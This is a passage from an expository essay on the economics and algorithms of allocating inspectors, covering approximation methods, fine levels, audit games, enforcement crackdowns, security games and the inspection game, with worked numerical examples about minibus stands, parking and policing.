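This is good advice for a large force. An administrator with 20 inspectors adds 5% to the payroll by hiring another, and if no threshold exceeds 0.25, a quarter of that person's time is enough. For an administrator with one inspector, following the same advice doubles the payroll. For the three stands, it means raising the budget from 0.5 to 1.5, even though 0.6 would deter everyone.

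A large force also needs the help less. Among the locations in the greedy plan, a unit of inspection prevents the least harm at the one where the budget runs out. Leaving that location unfinished therefore loses at most a fraction t/R of the generous total, where t is the location's threshold. With 20 inspectors and no threshold above 0.25, the greedy plan is within 1.25% of the optimum. A small force can lose almost half, so it has the most to gain from a better calculation, which usually costs much less than an inspector's salary.

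The theorem also compares a larger force using the greedy plan with a smaller force using the best plan. An administrator who hires another inspector could still improve on the greedy plan for the larger force. However the administrator computes the plan, the decision to hire depends on whether the extra harm prevented is worth the salary.

### Using more computing time

Jalota and colleagues also give a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, which lets the administrator choose how close to the optimum to get, though getting closer takes more computation. The administrator picks a whole number m and a small step δ. The algorithm tries every set of up to m locations to bring up to their thresholds, together with one further location whose coverage it varies in steps of δ. From each of these starting points, it fills the remaining locations in greedy order, skipping any whose threshold no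 longer fits. It keeps the best plan it finds.

With δ extra inspectors, this plan prevents at least 1 − 1/(m + 1) of the harm that the best plan prevents with the original budget. If the best plan deters users at m locations or fewer, the algorithm tries that exact set. Otherwise, one of the algorithm's starting sets contains the m most harmful locations that the best plan covers fully. Greedy filling then loses at most the harm at one other location. That harm is no greater than the harm at any of those m locations, so it is at most 1/(m + 1) of the total. The algorithm may need the extra δ inspectors to round coverage of the partly covered location up to the next step.

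For the three stands, m = 1 is enough to find the plan that prevents 50, because one of the starts brings both B and C up to their thresholds. But the running time grows as mL<sup>m+2</sup>/δ. Getting within 10% of the optimum for 448 stands, with δ = 0.1, would take about 10<sup>31</sup> steps, too many to be practical.

A table works far better at this scale. Suppose the administrator measures inspection probabilities in thousandths. The computer goes through the locations one at a time and records in the table, for every possible budget, the most harm that the administrator can prevent at the locations considered so far. To add a location, it tries each way of dividing the budget between the new location and the earlier ones. This technique, *dynamic programming*, is a standard way to find exact solutions to knapsack problems whose weights are small whole numbers.

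Extra coverage never reduces the harm prevented, so rounding every probability in the best plan up to the next thousandth only increases the number of inspectors needed, by at most 0.448 for 448 stands. Some of this increase is useful, because an administrator should inspect slightly above the thresholds anyway to avoid relying on ties. With ten inspectors, a fine of 500 rupees and an average benefit of 20 rupees, filling the table takes roughly 200 million simple steps, or a few seconds.

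Jalota and colleagues left open whether the problem has a *fully polynomial* scheme, whose running time grows polynomially with both L and 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of the optimum that the administrator is willing to lose. The 0-1 knapsack has such a scheme, and *Adjusted Winner* (2026) gives the running time of a well-known version as about n³/ε for n items. Jalota and colleagues thought extending this method to inspections would be challenging, because an inspection probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

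Their theorem about partial coverage avoids this problem. Some best plan covers at most one location partly, so an algorithm can try each location as the partly covered one. For the other locations, it rounds the harms down to multiples of a small unit and uses the knapsack method to find the least inspection needed to prevent each possible total. It then spends the remaining budget on the location being tried. If the unit is ε/L times the most harm that the administrator could prevent at any single location, rounding loses at most a fraction ε of the optimum. The procedure takes about L⁴/ε steps and needs no extra inspectors. Jalota and colleagues do not give this argument, but it answers their question by showing that a fully polynomial scheme exists for one user type per location.

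### When users at a location differ

Sorting no longer maximises revenue when a location has several types of user, because revenue peaks at each type's threshold. At a stand D with 50 users who gain $10 from queue-jumping, 50 who gain $30, and the usual $90 fine, revenue peaks at $900 when σ = 0.10 and at $1,125 when σ = 0.25. Between these peaks, revenue exceeds $900 only when σ is above 0.20.

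Moving from the first peak to the second is therefore also all-or-nothing. It takes 0.15 more inspection and adds $225 in revenue, but stopping too early loses revenue. Jalota and colleagues use this to prove, again from a partition problem, that maximising revenue is NP-hard even with two types of user per location. For the list 8, 7, 3, 2, they assign one number to each location, set its two thresholds at that number divided by 40 and by 20, and set the budget at 0.75. They choose how many users each location has so that every location yields the same revenue at its first peak, and moving to the second adds revenue equal to the location's assigned number.

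Bringing all four locations to their first peaks uses 0.50. The other 0.25 is left for moving locations to their second peaks, and revenue reaches its highest conceivable value only if the numbers at those locations add up to exactly 10.

The remedy is to replace each jagged revenue curve with its *concave upper envelope*, the lowest curve that never falls, never gets steeper and never dips below the real one. For stand D, the envelope runs straight from zero to $900 at σ = 0.10, then straight to $1,125 at σ = 0.25. The first segment brings in $9,000 per unit of inspection and the second $1,500. The administrator lists the segments from all locations, selects the steepest first, and stops when the next one doesn't fit in the remaining budget. The envelope matches the real curve at the ends of every segment, so the plan collects the full revenue shown by the envelope. As before, the administrator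 compares this plan with the best single location.

The envelopes play the same role as the generous rule, because the best total under them is at least the true optimum. The greedy plan falls short of that total by at most part of one segment. The method therefore collects at least half the optimal revenue, and with one more inspector it collects at least the optimum for the original budget.

The stopping rule can waste budget. Suppose we add a stand E, with 30 users who each gain $30, and the budget is 0.30. E brings in $2,700 per unit of inspection up to its threshold of 0.25. The method allocates 0.10 to D's first segment, then stops with $900 because E's segment needs 0.25 and only 0.20 is left. Inspecting D alone brings in $1,125, so the method chooses that plan instead. But revenue at E rises in a straight line up to the threshold, so using the leftover 0.20 there would have added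 $540 to the $900, for the optimal total of $1,440. An administrator should therefore check whether the leftover budget can still bring in revenue.

Jalota and colleagues use the same envelope when the goal is to prevent harm. Prevented harm never falls as coverage rises, so the administrator can safely spend the whole budget, and the two guarantees still hold.

Their approximation scheme extends to mixed types only if the number of types is fixed, and its running time grows very quickly with that number. They leave open whether a scheme exists when the number isn't fixed. The table works for any number of types, because it needs only the height of each location's curve at each thousandth. For prevented harm, it still matches the optimum for R with a small amount of extra budget, so it answers their question if that extra budget is allowed. For revenue, the administrator should round down,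 since rounding up could push σ past a threshold and end the fines. At each location, rounding down loses at most a thousandth of what a full-time inspector would collect if everyone who cheats under the original plan kept cheating.

### Quotas by area

Administrators often cannot place inspectors wherever they like. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, might want to keep the number of inspections in each state between a minimum and a maximum. Jalota and colleagues find that such quotas can make the greedy method perform very badly when the areas they apply to overlap.

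Suppose a central station shares a quota with each of ten outlying stops, so that the inspection probabilities of the station and any one stop may add up to at most 0.5. All eleven locations have a threshold of 0.5. The harm is 10 at each stop and 10.1 at the station, and the budget is large enough to deter everyone at the ten stops. The greedy method starts with the station because it ranks slightly higher, and this uses up all ten quotas. It prevents a harm of 10.1, whereas covering the ten stops instead would prevent 100. With more stops, the greedy method's share of the optimum shrinks towards zero.

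The method works better with *nested* quotas, where if two areas overlap, one lies inside the other, like counties within states. The administrator first uses the greedy order to decide how much inspection each of the smallest areas should get, within all the quotas. She then runs the greedy method separately inside each of those areas.

Even then, the result can be less than half the optimum. In an example from the paper, the budget is 0.3 and the first two of five locations share a maximum of 0.2.

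| Location | Harm | Threshold | Greedy coverage | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1.099 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| **3** | 0.999 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| **4** | 0.87 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.089 |
| **5** | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy plan falls just short of the thresholds at locations 2 and 3, one because of the quota and the other because of the budget. It prevents 1.21, about 41% of the best plan's 2.97.

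Extra inspectors fix this too, but the administrator now needs more of them. If the administrator adds one inspector for each of the smallest areas and raises the maximum quotas to make room for them, the method does at least as well as the optimum under the original quotas and budget. With one extra inspector for each area at the next level up instead, it achieves at least half of that optimum. For a US agency with quotas by county and state, guaranteeing half the optimum takes 50 more inspectors, one per state, and matching it takes more than 3,000, one per county. Low thresholds would reduce both numbers.

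If a police force has quotas only by beat, the next level up is the whole city, so one more officer secures the half guarantee, provided one beat can exceed its maximum by one. If every beat must have at least two officers, the force gets this guarantee without extra officers. This follows from the extra-inspector result, because two officers placed greedily in a beat do at least as well as one placed perfectly, and so at least as well as one assigned to a single location.

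Raising a quota by a whole inspector is a small change when the quota is 20, but it effectively abolishes a quota of 0.2, as in the example with five locations. An administrator may also have set the quota for fairness between areas, and may not be free to raise it. In such cases, the table is again better than the greedy method. The administrator builds one table for each county, deletes the entries that break its quota, and combines the counties into states in the same way. The maximum quotas then need to rise by only a thousandth for each location in the area.

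### When the administrator does not know what users gain

To use any of these methods, the administrator must know the thresholds, or at least the probability of each user type. Jalota and colleagues leave learning the types from repeated inspections to future work.

With one type of user per location, the administrator could find each threshold by repeated halving. She inspects with probability 0.5 for a while and sees whether users cheat. If they do, the threshold is higher, so she tries 0.75 next; if they don't, she tries 0.25. After seven rounds, she knows the threshold to within 0.01.

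The calculation is trivial, but the rounds may be slow because users respond to a new probability only after they notice it. If that takes a month, finding one threshold takes seven months. The budget also limits how many locations the administrator can test at high probabilities at once. With mixed types, she needs to learn a curve for each location, and each round reveals only one point on it. A large firm that is the only user at its site might obey during the test to make its threshold look low, then cheat once the administrator cuts back inspections.

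## Choosing the fine, and offenders who can move

The calculations so far assume that the fine is fixed and that each user stays at one location. An administrator who can raise the fine seems to need hardly any inspectors. If users can move, deterring them at one location may only send them to another.

### A higher fine instead of more inspectors

Deterring everyone at the three minibus stands takes an inspection budget of 0.60 visits a day when the fine is $90. With a $900 fine it takes 0.076, or a visit to one of the stands about every 13 days. With a $9,000 fine, one visit every four months would be enough.

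Becker made the general argument for larger fines and fewer inspections in *Crime and Punishment*. Inspections use up labour, but a fine only moves money from the offender to the authority, so a larger fine costs society nothing extra. If drivers care only about the expected fine, a parking authority can double the fine, halve the inspection probability and deter the same drivers with half the inspectors. It can repeat this until the fine is enormous and there are almost no inspections.

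Stanford charges $45, and economists have offered several reasons to keep the fine well below $9,000. The simplest is that people cannot pay more than they have. For a user at stand B with $500, any fine above $500 has the same effect as a fine of $500, so the deterrence threshold never falls below 30/530, or 0.057. In *The Optimal Tradeoff between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1979) therefore limit Becker's conclusion. They argue that if offenders are risk-neutral, the fine should equal their entire wealth.

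This limit matters more when users differ in wealth. Suppose half the users at B can pay only $90 and the others can pay $900. A $900 fine deters the richer users at an inspection probability of 0.032, but deterring everyone requires a probability of 0.25, the same as with a $90 fine.

Polinsky and Shavell's main concern is risk. In their model, some offences are worth committing because the offender gains more than others lose. For example, a plumber might gain $100 by parking illegally during an emergency and cause $20 of harm. The authority could charge $20 every time or $2,000 one time in a hundred. The average fine is the same, but a risk-averse plumber would prefer the first. With the entropic utility from the section on users' responses and θ = 0.001 per dollar, the plumber finds a 1% chance of a $2,000 fine as bad as a certain loss of $62. The plumber still parks, but bears an extra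 $42 of discomfort that benefits nobody. Polinsky and Shavell find that if catching people is cheap enough, the authority should catch everyone and charge a fine equal to the harm.

The objection applies only if some people go on offending. When everyone obeys, nobody bears the risk of a fine, and the only effect of risk aversion is to lower the threshold. Risk aversion therefore favours high fines for an administrator who wants to eliminate queue-jumping, unless inspectors sometimes accuse innocent users, who would then bear the risk too.

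Setting every fine at the maximum can also encourage worse offences. Suppose a marketplace inspects sellers with probability 0.08, always after the sale, and no seller can pay more than $300. Sellers can gain $10 from a mildly harmful item or $30 from a dangerous one. If both carry a $300 fine, the expected fine is $24 for either item, so sellers choose the dangerous one and make $6 on average. If the marketplace cuts the fine for the mild item to $25, selling it makes them $8 on average, so they switch to it.

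Economists call this *marginal deterrence*. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994), Mookherjee and Png study offenders who choose how harmful an act to commit while the authority monitors all acts at the same rate. They conclude that fines should rise with the harm. The argument holds only if there is a serious offence that the authority cannot fully deter. If the marketplace inspected with a probability above 0.10, a $300 fine would deter sales of both items.

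Drivers may also respond to fines differently than Becker assumed. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records with the full driving histories of more than a million cars. After a ticket, drivers' speeding rate fell by a third and re-offending by 70%, while a higher fine added little. If drivers learn more from getting caught than from the size of the fine, a few huge fines would deter less than many small ones. But these drivers were reacting to their own tickets, and might react differently to a published increase in everyone's fine.

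Politics also affects the choice of fine. Delhaye, Proost and Rousseau (2007), in *Catching or Fining Speeders*, compare policies with the same expected fine. Vulnerable road users prefer a higher fine than is best for society, and the fine is too low if only car drivers lobby effectively.

### When punishment costs the administrator too

Becker's argument assumes that increasing the fine has no drawbacks. But an employer who suspends or fires staff has to find replacements, and harsh rules make everyone fearful. Jeremiah Blocki and colleagues included these drawbacks in *audit games*, in which the administrator chooses both the inspection probabilities and the severity of punishment.

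In these games, an employee picks one target, such as a type of patient record to snoop on. The administrator commits to an audit probability σ<sub>i</sub> for each target i and a punishment x between 0 and 1. The employee is punished only if an audit catches the violation, but the administrator loses ax whether or not that happens, where a is a constant. This loss represents the harm of a fearful workplace and the expense of keeping spare staff in case of suspensions.

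Suppose a hospital has one auditor. Snooping on a celebrity's record is worth $1,000 to an employee and snooping on an ordinary record is worth $400, but either is worth nothing if the auditor checks that record. The largest possible punishment, x = 1, costs the employee and the hospital $1,000 each. Celebrity leaks are so damaging that the hospital wants any snooping to involve ordinary records, where an audit saves the hospital $10,000.

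The hospital must audit celebrity records often enough that the employee does not prefer them to ordinary records as targets, and can use the rest of the auditor's time on the ordinary ones. If the punishment is harsher, celebrity records need fewer audits, which leaves more time for ordinary records.

| Punishment | Audit probability, ordinary records | Saved by audits | Cost of punishment | Net |
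|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.29 | $2,857 | $0 | $2,857 |
| **$525** | 0.38 | $3,776 | $525 | $3,251 |
| **$1,000** | 0.41 | $4,118 | $1,000 | $3,118 |

The best punishment is about half the maximum, even though the employee could pay more, because a harsher one would do the hospital more harm than good.

The game assumes that the employee always snoops on something. If the employee can also leave the records alone, a punishment of about $632, with audit probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39, removes any gain from snooping. For about $107 more than the "best" policy, the hospital would have no leaks. An administrator who uses an audit game should therefore add a harmless target, worth nothing to the employee, to represent the choice not to snoop.

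To compute the best policy, the administrator finds, for each target, the best policy under which the employee would choose that target, then keeps the best of these. Each of these problems is difficult because the employee's expected punishment is σ<sub>i</sub> times x, and the administrator chooses both. Once she fixes x, the problem becomes a linear program, which a computer solves quickly, so she can try many closely spaced values of x. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* warns against narrowing the range by repeated halving, because the administrator's payoff can have several peaks as x rises.

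With one inspector, Blocki and colleagues' original method avoids the grid. At least one best policy audits every other target just enough to make it no more attractive than the chosen one, or not at all. The chosen target's audit probability and the punishment x therefore determine the rest of the policy. The best pair of values lies on an edge of the feasible region, since otherwise the administrator could gain by auditing the chosen target a little more. The algorithm searches the edges and the points where they cross by finding the roots of polynomials. For the hospital, the relevant edge is the line along which the auditor has no time left and the employee finds both types of record equally attractive.

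If there are several inspectors and each can audit anything, the usual budget constraint applies, but often a manager can audit only her own staff. For these cases, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* adds a limit on the total audit probability for each group of targets that only certain inspectors can audit. If only two managers can audit a group of five accounts, for example, the probabilities for those accounts can add up to at most 2. The number of limits can grow exponentially, but it stays manageable when there are few types of target or when managers' responsibilities barely overlap. The same search along edges then works. In a test of the simpler grid method with 200 targets and 100 inspectors, replacing individual assignments with these limits cut the average running time from 234 minutes to 81.

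The paper also lets the administrator set a separate punishment for each target. The best punishment is then always zero at the target the employee ends up choosing, because punishing violations there would cost money and push the employee towards targets the administrator wants to protect more.

### Whether to say where the inspectors are

Even when the fine is fixed, the administrator can choose how much to reveal about where inspectors will be. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares telling students exactly what an exam will cover to telling drivers where the police are.

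Suppose the police have ten patrols for 100 miles of road. A driver gains $1 per mile by speeding and pays a $9 fine if a patrol is on that mile. If the police keep all positions secret, the expected fine is 90 cents a mile and drivers speed everywhere. If the police publish the exact positions, drivers slow down only on those ten miles. If the police instead announce only that all ten patrols are somewhere on a particular 85 miles, the expected fine there is $1.06 a mile, so drivers obey on all 85 and speed on the other 15.

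With 12 patrols, complete secrecy works best because the expected fine is $1.08 on every mile. Both results follow from the $1 threshold. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be more concentrated for people who find it hard to comply, so teachers should tell students who struggle to learn exactly what the exam requires.

### Random crackdowns

Eeckhout and colleagues allow people's gains from crime to differ and ask what the police should do if they can treat identical-looking people differently. In their opening example, half of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other half commit crimes unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of a check, and all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. Suppose instead that eye colour is unrelated to crime and the police check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody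 with blue eyes. Then only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes commit crimes.

More generally, the share of people who offend is

1 − F(pT),

where p is the probability of a check, T is the penalty and F(pT) is the share of people whose gain is at most pT. Plotted against p, this gives a falling curve. If the police check one group with a low probability and another with a high one, the overall crime rate lies on the straight line between two points on the curve. Splitting people into groups helps wherever that line runs below the curve. Two groups are enough, for the same reason that the envelopes in the previous section have straight segments between two peaks.

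Whether crackdowns help therefore depends on how gains from cheating are distributed. Suppose a parking administrator can inspect each space with probability 0.2 on average and the fine is $90. If drivers' gains are spread evenly between $20 and $40, inspecting every space with the same probability deters nobody, because the expected fine is $18. Inspecting 45% of spaces with probability 0.44 and the rest not at all deters everyone who uses the inspected spaces and leaves the other 55% of drivers cheating.

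Now suppose drivers' gains from cheating follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10, so most gain little and progressively fewer gain more. If the administrator inspects all spaces equally, 17% of drivers cheat. If the administrator doubles inspections for half the spaces and ignores the rest, 51% cheat. Equal inspection works better here because the first inspections deter the most drivers and each further increase deters fewer.

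Eeckhout and colleagues argue that Lazear's scheme is usually too extreme, because it leaves some areas unpoliced. If a little policing would deter many people there, the police should provide it and accept a smaller crackdown area.

They tested their theory on motorways in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. Police announced radar controls in newspapers, on the radio and online. Each announcement named a stretch of 30 to 40 kilometres and a six-hour period, but not the direction, exact position or hours of operation. The police set the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated the stretches almost mechanically, so announced stretches were probably no more prone to speeding than others. The data cover 6.5 million vehicles between 2000 and 2003.

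The theory predicts only two levels of policing. On the A14 motorway, drivers faced about a 24% chance of being monitored during announced controls and 1.7% otherwise, with almost nothing in between. The data don't fit the theory exactly, because the chance also differed slightly depending on whether the police had announced a control on another road.

The theory also predicts that a larger budget will lead to more crackdowns of the same intensity. After a reorganisation, the number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. The share of road sections and time slots with announced controls rose from 1.2% to 6.2%, while the intensity of those controls stayed about the same. The chance of unannounced monitoring on the A14 rose from 1.1% to 2.4% but remained far below the level under announced controls.

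Announcements reduced speeding modestly. On the A10, the chance of monitoring rose from 0.8% to 20%, and the number of drivers speeding fell by 5 to 15.5%, depending on the statistical model. On the A14, the number fell by 8 to 19%. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that 10,000 more tickets would deter about 4,000 speeders and cost about $5,700, including drivers' lost time. They calculate that this spending is worthwhile if a life is worth about $6.8 million. That value is within the usual range of estimates, so the police budget was probably about right.

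These data show that the police behaved roughly as the theory recommends, but they do not show that crackdowns work better than even policing. The police used only two levels of policing, so nobody observed how many drivers would speed at a level in between. Eeckhout and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace the curve relating speeding to policing, and rely on the police's choices as evidence of its shape.

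The police also had a reason for crackdowns that has little to do with thresholds. Their budget limited the number of tickets they could process, not the hours they could run radar. Monitoring heavily where few people speed and lightly where more do produces fewer tickets than monitoring everywhere at the same average level. Crackdowns can therefore be the best policy under a limit on tickets, even when uniform monitoring would be best under a limit on hours.

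A crackdown can keep deterring people after it ends. Dilmé and Garrett (2015) attribute this "residual deterrence" to the cost of moving enforcement resources. After a publicised arrest, would-be offenders know that officers were recently active nearby and, because moving them is costly, probably still are.

### Offenders who choose where to cheat

Crackdowns work only if people cannot easily switch groups. Citizens cannot change their eye colour. A Belgian driver who slows down by 20 km/h loses only about three minutes over 40 kilometres, so few would take country roads or travel hours earlier to avoid the radar. A queue-jumper can switch much more easily between two stands that are close together.

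Suppose the fine is $90, an inspector's presence prevents the fraud, and the budget is 0.2. Fraud is worth $30 at the first stand and $10 at the second, so the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.10. The table shows how much one offender who can use either stand expects to gain under three plans.

| Plan | Inspection probabilities | Gain at first stand | Gain at second stand | Offender's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
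| **Secure the second stand** | 0.10 and 0.10 | $18 | $0 | $18 |
| **Protect only the first** | 0.20 and 0 | $6 | $10 | $10 |
| **Equalise** | 0.18 and 0.02 | $8.20 | $8.20 | $8.20 |

If each stand had its own users, securing the second would at least deter the people there, but the mobile offender goes to the first. To minimize the offender's best gain, the administrator has to make the two stands equally attractive. Otherwise the offender picks the better one, and the administrator can lower the gain there by moving inspection from the other stand.

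Deterring fraud completely means removing the gain at both stands, which takes a budget of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 whether or not users can move. But mobility removes much of the benefit of a smaller budget. Below 0.35, each increase lowers the offender's gain without stopping the fraud.

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Christopher Kiekintveld, Jain, Pita and colleagues, 2009) applies the same logic to any number of targets with an algorithm called ORIGAMI. The algorithm starts with the target that is most attractive when unguarded and adds cover until that target is only as attractive as the next one. It then adds cover to both, keeping them equally attractive, until they match the third, and continues until it runs out of inspectors or covers some target completely. Here it gives the first stand cover of 0.167, which lowers the gain there to $10,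 then splits the remaining 0.033 between the two stands so that their gains fall together.

Jain and colleagues call the equally attractive targets the *attack set*. They prove that ORIGAMI's plan is optimal for the defender if guarding a target always makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The algorithm doesn't use the size of the defender's losses, even though those losses determined where to inspect when users stayed in place. They matter only when the attacker chooses among the equally attractive targets. Researchers usually assume that the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender, so a cautious administrator, who would not rely on this, should inspect the more harmful location slightly more.

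When each location has a separate administrator, nobody is responsible for equalising across locations. A stand manager who adds inspections makes other stands relatively more attractive to offenders and ignores the harm this causes there. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* argues that this is likely to make defenders spend too much on security, because each tries to send attackers elsewhere.

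### Hot spots and displacement

A model with one attacker choosing among targets suits terrorism well but car theft poorly, because thieves compete with each other. Lazzati and Menichini model a large population of potential offenders, each of whom chooses an area or decides not to offend. Offenders in the same area share a fixed amount to steal, so each additional one leaves less for the others. The police move first, choosing how many officers to send to each area.

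In the basic version, people keep entering an area until the next thief would gain nothing. If the police add officers there, some thieves stop offending altogether, because they would gain nothing by moving to other areas either. Crime rises elsewhere only if the police took the extra officers from other areas. Thieves being able to move easily is therefore not enough to cause displacement.

Displacement returns when obeying the law becomes less attractive as more people do it. For example, if former thieves look for legal work and push down wages, some people go back to stealing in other areas. Displacement can also be severe if thieves help each other, making crime more profitable where it is more common.

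Lazzati and Menichini also find that the police should send more officers to high-crime areas, but not enough to make all areas equally safe. In their example, two areas are the same size, but the first has twice as much to steal and half the risk of arrest per officer. Crime is lowest when two-thirds of the police go to the first area. If we assume 100 people and one unit of police, 12 people then offend in the first area and six in the second. Sending four-fifths of the police to the first area would make the two equally safe, but ten people would offend in each, for a total of 20 instead of 18.

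This differs from ORIGAMI, which equalises the offender's gains rather than the amount of crime. Here, under both plans, offenders gain nothing in either area, so the police can concentrate on the area where an extra officer prevents the most crime.

Better street lighting or cameras in one of two areas can reduce crime in both. They make the first area less attractive to offenders, so the police can move some officers to the second.

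How quickly offenders learn also matters. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that if people need time to discover where enforcement has increased, police can concentrate on the most productive location before offenders adjust. The section on experiments covers their field trial.

### Hiding contraband among many containers

A smuggler with many packages can spread them over several places at once. McCann and Dahan, in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, model a smuggler who hides items of different values in locations with limited space. The inspector has teams with different chances of finding the hidden items, and sends at most one team to each location. The inspector tries to maximize the total value found, while the smuggler tries to minimize it.

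In their example, five locations have room for 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 items. Four teams detect hidden items with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.55. The inspector rotates the best three teams among the three largest locations, so each of those locations has a detection probability of 0.83. The weakest team always goes to the fourth location, and nobody inspects the fifth.

The rotation again equalises risk across the three large locations, because the smuggler would move more valuable items to any that was safer than the others. The fifth location can stay uninspected because it has room for only one item. The smuggler hides one of the two most valuable items there, but cannot move the rest there. Limited space therefore restricts displacement, a constraint that neither the mobile queue-jumper nor the attacker in a standard security game faces. Overall, the inspector finds about 68% of the hidden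 value.

These strategies depend only on how the inspector's teams rank by detection rate, not on the rates themselves. McCann and Dahan conclude that an inspector gains nothing by hiding those rates. The inspector must still keep the day's schedule secret, as with parking patrols.

One model covers seaports in California and Florida, with a budget of $1 million a year for dog teams, X-ray teams and trainees. If the agency knew which of six possible mixes of drugs was coming each week, instead of treating all six as equally likely, it would seize about $20 million more a year in California and $7 million more in Florida. The best purchases depended on how concentrated the traffic was. An agency that knew little about the cargo should buy a few accurate teams in California, where two ports handle 76% of container traffic, and a larger number of cheaper teams in Florida, where the top two handle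 41%.

The dollar figures depend on rough assumptions, for example that the coast guard intercepts 10% of drugs and that smugglers can use 30% of containers from regions they control. The model also fixes the amount of drugs that smugglers send and includes no fine, so extra inspections can raise seizures but cannot deter anyone.

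## Inspectors who cannot commit in advance

Most of the plans so far depend on the administrator resisting the temptation to cancel inspections once everyone obeys. Users who expect her to cancel them won't believe the announced probabilities.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*, in which the two sides choose at the same time. (In the benefit audits of the next section, users move first.) For example, a single user at minibus stand B gains $30 by jumping the queue and pays a $90 fine if caught. An inspection costs the administrator $10, and catching the user is worth $50 because it prevents $50 of harm. Each cell lists the administrator's payoff first.

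| | User cheats | User obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −$10, −$90 | −$10, $0 |
| **Stay away** | −$50, $30 | $0, $0 |

No cell is stable, because one side always does better by switching. If the user cheats, the administrator wants to inspect, but the user then prefers to obey. Once the user obeys, the administrator prefers not to inspect, which makes the user want to cheat again. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

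The user is indifferent at the deterrence threshold, so the inspection probability is 0.25. The administrator is indifferent when the $10 cost of an inspection equals $50 times the probability of fraud, so the user cheats with probability 0.2.

Now suppose the fine doubles to $180. The threshold drops to 30/210, so inspections fall to one day in seven. But the fine does not appear in the administrator's condition, so the user still cheats on one day in five. Queue-jumpers now succeed on 17% of days instead of 15%, because inspections are rarer. The extra harm cancels out the administrator's savings on inspections, so the total cost stays at $10 a day.

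To picture this, suppose the fine goes up and users obey at first. Inspectors then find less fraud and make fewer visits, so fraud rises again until visits are worth their cost. The fraud rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the gain from a catch, so halving that cost would halve the fraud.

An administrator who can commit does much better. If she inspects with probability 0.26, the user would lose $1.20 on average by cheating, and so obeys. The inspections cost $2.60 a day and no harm occurs. Doubling the fine now helps, because she can reduce the inspection probability to 0.15 and pay only $1.50 a day. In this game, Becker's case for high fines therefore depends on commitment.

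The two administrators inspect at almost the same rate, and only the user's response differs. Likewise, von Stengel finds that when an inspector spreads a few inspections over time, as in the arms-control models, the best random schedule is the same with or without commitment.

### The dispute over fines

Tsebelis (1990) turned the result on fines into a general criticism of the economics of crime. He argued that crime is a game between criminals and the police, and that under many conditions harsher penalties have no effect on crime in equilibrium.

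One objection concerns the payoffs. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke them down into components, rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. For example, if the administrator at stand B keeps the fines, a catch is worth $140 instead of $50, and the fraud rate is 7%. Doubling the fine raises the value of a catch to $230 and cuts fraud to 4%.

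Large changes in the fine can affect the fraud rate even if the administrator doesn't keep the money. A driver who gains $30 by parking illegally will do so every day if the fine is $25, however often officers visit. At $35, frequent inspections can deter the driver, and the equilibrium fraud rate drops from 100% to 20% if the other numbers stay the same. Further increases in the fine leave the rate at 20%.

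The equilibrium is also open to doubt because both sides are indifferent between their options there, so neither has a reason to choose exactly the equilibrium probabilities. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) instead uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how more successful behaviour spreads through a population. The section on experiments covers laboratory tests of the original prediction.

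### Inspectors on a fixed budget

The inspection game also assumes that the administrator saves $10 whenever an inspector stays at home. If inspectors are salaried, she saves nothing by keeping them at home, and she is tempted instead to move them to wherever the fraud is.

In the earlier example with three stands, the harm is 12 at A and 25 each at B and C, and the thresholds are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25. With commitment and an inspection budget of 0.55, the administrator deters everyone at B and C and uses the remaining 0.05 at A. This prevents harm of 50.6. But all the fraud is then at A, so each morning she would prefer to send the inspector there. Without commitment, users at B and C anticipate this and begin to cheat.

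In equilibrium, 48% of users at B and C cheat. A visit to either stand prevents harm of 0.48 × 25 = 12, the same as a visit to A, so the administrator has no reason to move an inspector. The administrator inspects each stand with the same probability as under commitment, but prevents harm of only 32.6.

Raising the fine from $90 to $100 changes none of these fraud rates, as Tsebelis would predict. At $101, however, the three thresholds add up to slightly less than 0.55, so the inspector can deter everyone. With no fraud anywhere, the administrator gains nothing by moving her. A fine can therefore end fraud even if the administrator cannot commit in advance, provided that the inspectors are already on the payroll and the thresholds add up to no more than the inspection budget. I think this describes parking patrols better than a game in which the administrator pays for each visit separately.

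Inspectors' hours are a renewable resource, because the administrator gets new hours each period but cannot save unused ones. If she expels anyone she catches, each expulsion leaves more hours for watching the rest. Suppose a marketplace seller commits fraud on a share y of sales, the chance of getting caught is qy, and sellers who get caught lose everything they made that period. The seller's expected income from fraud is then proportional to y(1 − qy), which is highest at y = 1/(2q), or at y = 1 if q is below one half.

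With q = 0.8, the seller cheats on 62.5% of sales and gets caught half the time. No seller accepts a higher risk, because the extra fraud would add less income than it put at risk. As the marketplace expels sellers and watches the rest more closely, q rises and they cheat less.

### Reputation and delegation

An administrator may keep her promise to inspect to protect her reputation. At stand B, cancelling the inspections saves $2.60 a day until users notice. If users then stop believing her announcements, she returns to the inspection game and loses $10 a day. She will keep inspecting if she cares about next year, but may not if she expects to leave before users notice.

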